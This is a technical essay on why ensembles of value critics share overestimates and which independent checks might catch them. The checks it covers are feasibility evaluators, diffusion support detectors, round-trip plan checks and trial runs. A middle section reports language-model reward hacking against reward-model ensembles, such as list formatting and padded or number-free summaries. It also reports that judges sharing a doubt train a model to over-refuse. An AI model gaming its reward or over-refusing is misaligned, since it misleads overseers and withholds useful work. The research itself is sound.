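Sheikh and Bölöni's remedy rewards the critics for having weights of unequal overall size. It improved returns in three games, but it doesn't directly ensure that the critics extrapolate differently. In a common type of network, for example, doubling one layer's weights and offsets and halving the next layer's weights changes the size of the weights without changing any output.

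### How pessimism steers the search

Pessimism changes which errors an agent finds. Suppose a policy can move up to 10 units from a recorded action, in any combination of two directions. In each direction, the true value falls by 1 per unit, but the critics' average prediction rises by 1 per unit. The critics' slopes differ in the first direction, with a standard deviation of 2, and are identical in the second.

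| Score the policy maximises | Move in first direction | Move in second direction | Overestimate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 7.1 | 7.1 | 28 | 14 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The penalty discourages movement in the first direction, so the policy moves only in the second. Pessimism still helps, because the overestimate shrinks from 28 to 20. But the disagreement shrinks from 14 to 0, so a warning based on it would miss the remaining error, even though it would have flagged a policy chosen without the penalty.

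Discarding the pairs with high disagreement had the same effect in the earlier maze example with 1,000 pairs. So if disagreement falls during training, the policy may have returned to familiar actions, or it may have moved to places where the critics all make the same error.

### The parallel in language models

Language model researchers found the same problem with ensembles of reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. Pretraining teaches a network general language from a large body of text, and fine-tuning then teaches it to predict human ratings. The 25 models were about equally accurate on new examples of the kind they had trained on. When the researchers optimised a language model against a single reward model, the reward models increasingly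 disagreed about how to rank its answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs, so at that stage disagreement did signal exploited errors.

Ensembles of five reward models reduced the problem. In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a post, and the one with the highest reward score was chosen. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when the score came from a single reward model, 87.3% when it came from an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% when it came from an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average score made little difference. A similar result in route planning had surprised Eysenbach and colleagues. These results suggest that much of the benefit in both cases came from averaging out individual errors.

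Some exploits survived in every ensemble. The share of chat answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the rated examples to about 50%. Summaries of posts doubled in length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these habits highly. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, and that optimisation moves the answers to regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

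Later work with language models as judges reaches similar conclusions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share. It also warns against discarding the answers judges disagree on most, since a single judge may have spotted a problem the others missed. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when judges share a doubt, the model trained on their scores learns to refuse, and that this effect persists with a jury of judges. It also cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, so choosing judges from several companies may add less variety than it appears to.

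### What more varied critics can change

The table gives a rough judgement of how much three kinds of variety help with each cause.

| Cause of the shared error | Separate training runs | Different or resampled data | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected pairs that start with high values | Only if the starting values differ widely | Only if new data connect the pair or correct its value | Little |
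| Too many lucky trips in a small dataset | No | Yes | No |
| A loss that favours lucky outcomes | No | No | No |
| Data that show only good behaviour | Little | Only if new data include failures | Sometimes |
| Networks that treat both sides of a wall as alike | Little | Yes, if new data cover the detour | Yes, if one of them represents the wall |

Training critics independently is harder than it sounds. In *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave each of five critics its own starting weights and its own random batches of experience, which worked better in video games than giving them all the same batches. But all five learned from the ensemble's mean and drew from one store of experience, so their errors remained correlated. Separate targets and separate stores would remove these two sources of correlation,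 although Liang and colleagues found one shared store better for learning because it held more diverse experience.

Training each critic on a different resample of the data can expose errors caused by lucky trips. If 3 of 10 recorded trips along the route above happened to take 5 steps, every critic trained on all ten would learn from an average of 36.5 steps, 9 too few. If each critic instead trains on ten trips drawn at random from those ten, with repeats allowed, the averages vary with a standard deviation of about 6.5 steps, which is enough disagreement to notice. However, a trip that occurs once in a large dataset is missing from about 37% of such samples, so the critics will also disagree about real links that only one trip covers.

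Resampling cannot reveal a region that is missing from the original data, and neither new data nor new architectures correct the loss. Varying the loss across critics would help more with errors caused by luck. On the route above, a critic with $\kappa = 0.5$ predicts 45.5 steps and one with $\kappa = 0.9$ predicts 27.5, and no amount of data closes this gap. The two would also differ where some recorded actions were better than others, so the gap would show that outcomes vary but not whether luck or better actions caused the variation.

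## What other checks can catch an overestimate that the critics share?

A second check adds protection only if it fails for different reasons than the critics do. Suppose that disagreement misses a fraction $a$ of the overestimates an agent would act on, that another check misses a fraction $b$, and that their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. The fraction that gets past both is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

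With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$, both checks miss 8% of overestimates if their misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 18%, hardly better than the 20% that the second check misses alone. False alarms can also add up. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of the good options, the two together can reject up to 10%.

### Can the agent get there at all?

Critics often overrate a goal because no training example showed that the agent can't reach it. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) train a separate network, the feasibility evaluator, to estimate whether the agent can reach a target, meaning a future state or subgoal. The evaluator works alongside planners that use a learned model, the generator, to propose targets.

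The researchers illustrate the problem with a small grid world. The agent must collect a sword and a shield and then fight a monster, while avoiding lava squares that end the episode. It can't drop an item once it has picked it up. Targets fall into three types:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Some policy leads from the current state to the target | An agent with only the sword aims for the square with the shield |
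| Not a real state | The environment contains no such state | A picture of the grid without an agent in it |
| Real but unreachable from here | The state exists, but no policy leads to it from the current state | An agent with both items aims for a state in which it has neither |

A list of valid states would catch the second type but not the third, which depends on where the agent starts. The third type is also the most like a false shortcut, since both states are real and may be common in the data.

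Let $D(s,g)$ be the number of steps the agent's policy takes to get from $s$ to target $g$. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training applies the rule

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g).$$

The right-hand distance is 0 if $s'$ satisfies the target, and infinite if the episode ended at $s'$ without reaching it. For an unreachable target, no recorded step has a right-hand distance of 0, so repeated updates keep raising the estimate.

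The evaluator predicts a distribution over arrival times instead of a single number. In the experiments, the distribution has 16 bins. Each of the first 15 gives the probability of arriving after exactly that many steps, and the last covers all longer times, including never arriving. Adding up the first five bins gives the probability of arriving within five steps, and the same network can be used for any limit up to 15 steps.

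The cap also helps the evaluator recognise unreachable targets sooner. If each round of training adds one step, a target that at first looks one step away reaches the last bin after 15 rounds. An ordinary critic that starts at 0 needs 500 rounds to raise its estimate for the same target to 500 steps. Because of the cap, however, the evaluator can't distinguish a target 20 steps away from an impossible one.

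The distribution can also show when a short predicted distance depends on luck. The earlier route takes 5 steps with probability 0.1 and 50 steps otherwise. A critic with an expectile of 0.99 predicts 8.8 steps for it, but a well-trained evaluator puts 10% of the probability in the fifth bin and 90% in the last. The threshold determines whether this stops the agent. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues reject targets with a probability below 5%, which would not exclude this route.

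### What the evaluator has to see in training

If an evaluator trains only on later states of the same episode, all its training targets are ones that the agent reached. Zhao (2025) warns in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an improperly trained evaluator can make false estimates of its own, and that more training of the same kind won't simply fix them.

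Zhao and colleagues therefore mix three sources of targets. Half come from the same episode, including earlier states, and teach the evaluator about short distances. A quarter come from the generator, which can supply nonexistent states that no recorded episode contains. The last quarter come from other episodes of the same task. For example, if the agent took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, a shield-only state from the second is an unreachable target from a sword-only state in the first. Neither episode contains both states, so this pair can only come from combining them.

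These cross-episode pairs resemble the random goals that hurt a standard critic in Ke, Lin and colleagues' offline tests. CGCIVL's penalty lowers the values of such pairs. The evaluator has no such penalty, and its learning rule alone may not be enough offline. In the earlier four-state example, no recorded step leaves $s_3$. If the episode ended there, the rule makes the distance from $s_3$ to the goal infinite and the error disappears. If only the recording stopped there, the rule gives no target for $s_3$, and the evaluator may extrapolate as the critics did.

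### What the controlled experiments found

The researchers added the evaluator to three planning agents and ran each experiment with 20 random seeds. In the main test, an agent called Skipper trained for 1.5 million steps on 50 layouts of the sword-and-shield world, each 12 by 12 squares. It was then tested on new layouts with varying amounts of lava. The world was small enough for the researchers to compute the true distances and compare the estimates with them.

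About 3% of the generator's proposals were not real states, and about 5% were real but unreachable. Even these rates can spoil many plans, because LEAP, the second agent, builds a chain of up to three subgoals, and one bad subgoal ruins the chain. At a combined rate of 8%, 22% of randomly drawn three-step chains would contain a bad subgoal. That figure does not account for the planner's preference for chains that look shortest. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that the researchers tested it on an 8-by-8 grid instead.

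With the evaluator, Skipper's distance estimates were significantly more accurate for both kinds of unreachable target. Skipper also chose such targets less often and succeeded more often in new layouts. LEAP improved in the same ways. The third agent, Dyna, trains its value estimates on imagined next states. It performed better when the evaluator rejected states that the agent was unlikely to reach in one step.

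The best training mixture differed between worlds. Skipper generalised best in the sword-and-shield world when half the targets came from other episodes. In a second world without items to collect, where every real state stays reachable, it did best when half came from the generator. A designer who doesn't know which kind of unreachable target is more common may have to settle for a mixture of all three sources.

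The evaluator is only partly independent of the critics. Its training pairs and treatment of lucky outcomes differ from those of many critics, but like them it learns from its own estimates and from the same stored experience. If no episode touched a certain wall, the evaluator may also extrapolate through it. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with a critic ensemble, so we don't know how much the errors they miss overlap. Running the evaluator takes little compute, with one pass through a small network per target, though training also requires running the generator.

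### Does the option resemble the data?

A data-support detector measures how much an input resembles the training data. It can do this without value estimates, so an error in the critics can't directly distort its measurement. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a detector into DOSER, an offline method that uses diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data.

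DOSER trains one diffusion model on recorded actions and another on recorded states. To test an action $a$ in state $s$, it adds random noise $\varepsilon$ at scale $\sigma$ and lets the first model, $f$, restore the action. The score is the distance between the original and the restored action:

$$E(s,a) = \lVert a - f(a+\sigma\varepsilon,\ \sigma,\ s)\rVert.$$

The model restores familiar actions well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a high score suggests that the action is out-of-distribution. The alarm threshold is a percentile of the scores on the training data. For instance, a threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the actions in the training data.

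Wang and colleagues compared detectors of unfamiliar state-action pairs on a one-dimensional track with positions from −10 to 10. Diffusion scores separated familiar from unfamiliar pairs across the whole range, while an ensemble of dynamics models, which predict the next state, often classified unfamiliar pairs as familiar. This suggests that a support detector can identify missing data that an ensemble fails to detect, although the test didn't use an ensemble of critics.

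Rarity does not imply overestimation, however. A strict detector would have rejected many of the unfamiliar goals that GOAT reached on the open plane. It would also accept a frequently recorded route through a black hole, even if every critic overestimated its value.

DOSER tries to separate useful unfamiliar actions from harmful ones. A learned dynamics model predicts the state each unfamiliar action leads to. The action counts as useful if that state is familiar and its value is at least as high as that of the state the best familiar action leads to. Useful actions receive a bonus equal to the difference between the two states' values. All other unfamiliar actions count as harmful, and training pushes their values towards the lowest possible return.

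This second stage reintroduces the critics' errors. Suppose the best familiar action leads to a state with a value of −20. An unfamiliar action leads to a state that also appears in the data, with a true value of −40 but an estimate of −8 because value has leaked through a wall. DOSER classes the unfamiliar action as beneficial and adds a bonus of 12. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on an accurate dynamics model, but this error can occur even with a perfect one. For a check that is independent of the critics, an agent should use only the first stage.

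The second stage also added little in tests on nine locomotion datasets. Penalising all unfamiliar actions gave an average score of 91.6, penalising only the detrimental ones gave 92.1, and the full method gave 93.2. These scores measure returns, so they don't show how many overestimates the detector found.

If the detector scores states and goals separately, it misses unfamiliar pairs of familiar states. If it instead learns from pairs within single trajectories, it flags every pair connected only by combining trajectories, including those that TD learning joined correctly. The second version seems better suited to a route planner's short hops, because a real five-step hop should resemble some five-step stretch in the data, while a hop through a thick wall should not. If the wall is thin, the diffusion model may treat the two sides as alike, as the critics do.

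### Reading the actions back from a plan

The round-trip check applies to the dynamics model, a different learned component. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies latent world models, which predict how actions will change a compressed description of a camera image. A standard planner samples 300 action sequences, picks the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal image, and samples new sequences near them. It repeats this for 30 rounds.

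More search made some plans worse. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

Familiarity scores hardly separated the failed plans from the successful ones. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example had an AUC of 0.47 on Wall, about the same as guessing, because the planner had steered the predictions towards realistic endings. A detector based on familiarity may therefore do much worse on options a planner has selected than on random ones.

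The check uses the fact that a plan contains both actions and predicted states. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions connect them. If its answer differs from the planned actions, the plan is inconsistent with its own prediction. The world models here predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state. The network therefore estimates only the sum of each block. For a candidate plan with predicted cost $\hat{c}$ and average squared mismatch $r$, the planner minimises

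$$\hat{c} + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{sd}(\hat{c})}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}\,r,$$

where the standard deviations cover the candidates in the current round and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table shows success rates without replanning. CEM is the planner described above, and MPPI is another sampling planner. The third column gives the share of problems that the planner solved in some round but no longer solved at the end.

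| World model and task | Planner | Solved, then lost | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| LeWM, two rooms | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| JEPA-WM, pushing | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It helped most where the planner failed on many problems. Where the planner failed on few, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered the success rate, so applying it everywhere would be a mistake.

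On Wall, penalising disagreement among five predictors raised success from 39% to 61%, less than the 76% reached with the round-trip check. The released training data for DINO-WM contained position labels that showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. Four of the five predictors were retrained versions, and if they learned from the same labels, they would have shared much of the resulting error.

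The check does not transfer to errors in a critic, because a critic returns one number and no network can recover a sequence of actions from it. The nearest equivalent is to test whether the critic's values are consistent with each other, but the wrong values in the four-state example are consistent with every recorded step. An accurate dynamics model does not solve the problem either. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), plans for distant goals failed even with exact dynamics, which is consistent with the fact that distance between image features does not estimate whether the agent can reach the goal.

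A planner that combines a critic with a dynamics model could still use the round-trip check on the dynamics model, but the check might reject good plans from models that plan well despite inaccurate state predictions. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trained a world model only to predict goal-reaching values. On one manipulation task, that model succeeded 78.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for a version trained to predict states, even though its state predictions were far less accurate.

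### Going there and counting the steps

Trial attempts are the most independent check, because the result comes from the environment. The agent predicts an arrival time, heads for the goal, and compares the prediction with the outcome.

The prediction must first be in steps. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) trains values between −1 and 0. Multiplying a value by the maximum task length and reversing the sign gives the remaining steps, so an error of 0.01 means the same number of steps at any distance. With a discounted critic, the agent can use the conversion formula given earlier. Opryshko and colleagues also raise any prediction below 1 step to 1, since every trip takes at least one action.

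Recorded arrivals are a weaker substitute for trials that fix the goal in advance and count the failures. Hu and Xu use recorded arrivals for Monte Carlo learning, so an untrained value can't spread from state to state. However, hindsight relabelling leaves out trips that never arrived. In the earlier black-hole example with only one useful exit, every recorded arrival would take one step, no matter how many trips failed.

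Leaving failed attempts out of the average can also hide an overestimate. Suppose a critic predicts 8 steps, and in ten attempts with a limit of 40 steps the agent arrives six times, always after 8 steps. The average arrival time of the successful attempts matches the prediction. But the critic was much too optimistic, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the average return over all ten attempts corresponds to 59 steps if the four failures would never have arrived, and to about 20 if all four would have arrived just after the limit.

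When false edges are rare, one failure to follow an edge is weak grounds for concluding that the edge is false. Suppose 1% of a graph's edges are false, and the policy completes a real edge 90% of the time and never completes a false one. After one failed attempt, the probability that the edge is false is only 9%. It rises to 50% after two failures and 91% after three. If favoring short routes has raised the share of false edges in the plans to 20%, the probability is 71% after one failure. Emmons and colleagues delete an edge as soon as the agent fails to follow it, which works better when plans contain many false edges than when they contain few.

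A weak policy can also cause failures. On a physical robot without a map, the agent can attempt control trips between states that a recorded trajectory connects in about the predicted number of steps. If it fails on these trips as often as on the suspect hop, the value estimate for that hop may be right.

Tian and colleagues use trials to judge a whole planner, executing its plan after every round of search and counting the problems it solves but then fails after more search. They suggest starting with about 50 problems. With 30 rounds and 25 actions per plan, that makes 37,500 actions, which is far more practical in a simulator than on a robot. Across 14 settings, the share of problems lost this way had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the benefit of the round-trip check. A modest number of trials can thus show where a less demanding check is worth using.

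An offline agent can't run trials, and some attempts are too dangerous or can't be undone. For example, an agent that picks up the sword to test a route can't return to a state without it. A short test can also miss rare failures. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### Combining the checks

Adding up all the available scores can make a warning worse. Vakalis (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* with ensembles that predict future states instead of values, as those in *Query the Agent* do. In one family of models, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error for the kind of actions a trained policy takes, but only 0.027 for random actions. Weighting disagreement and a data-support score equally improved the ranking slightly in that family.

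Vakalis applied the same combined formula, unadjusted, to two other families. Its rank correlation was 0.756 in one, compared with 0.776 for disagreement alone, and 0.388 in the other, compared with 0.417. The support score alone reached 0.521 and 0.140. These tests used dynamics models on a single task, so the results may not hold for critics. They do suggest keeping the checks separate until trials show that a combined score works better.

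The following procedure for a route planner is a synthesis of the results above, and no study appears to have tested it as a whole:

1. Plan with the combination suggested earlier, pessimistic distances and a soft penalty on long edges.
2. Run the feasibility evaluator and the support detector on each hop of the chosen plan, with a separate threshold for each. A plan with 20 hops needs only 20 evaluations by each check, instead of one for every pair in the graph.
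3. Remove each hop in turn and plan again. The increase in route length shows how much the plan depends on that hop. In the earlier corridor example, the false edge from state 250 to state 750 saves 497 steps, so it should be among the first to test, even if every other check approves it.
4. Where failure is cheap, try the flagged hops and the hops that save the most, several times each. Count failures as well as arrival times, and make control trips of similar length.
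5. Increase the length of any hop that fails, and plan again, because the new route may depend on a different overestimate. If no plan passes within the trial budget, decline the goal or ask the user.

An agent that can't act has to stop after the third step, but it can still treat a hop as suspect if the hop saves hundreds of steps and is unlike anything in the data. The largest-hop ratio could miss such a hop.

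A fair test would give the full procedure and a simpler rival the same number of trials. The rival would use its trials on hops chosen at random from its plans. The test should also record which false hops each check misses. If the evaluator and the support detector mostly miss the same hops as the critics, the agent would do better to drop both checks and use the computation for more trials.
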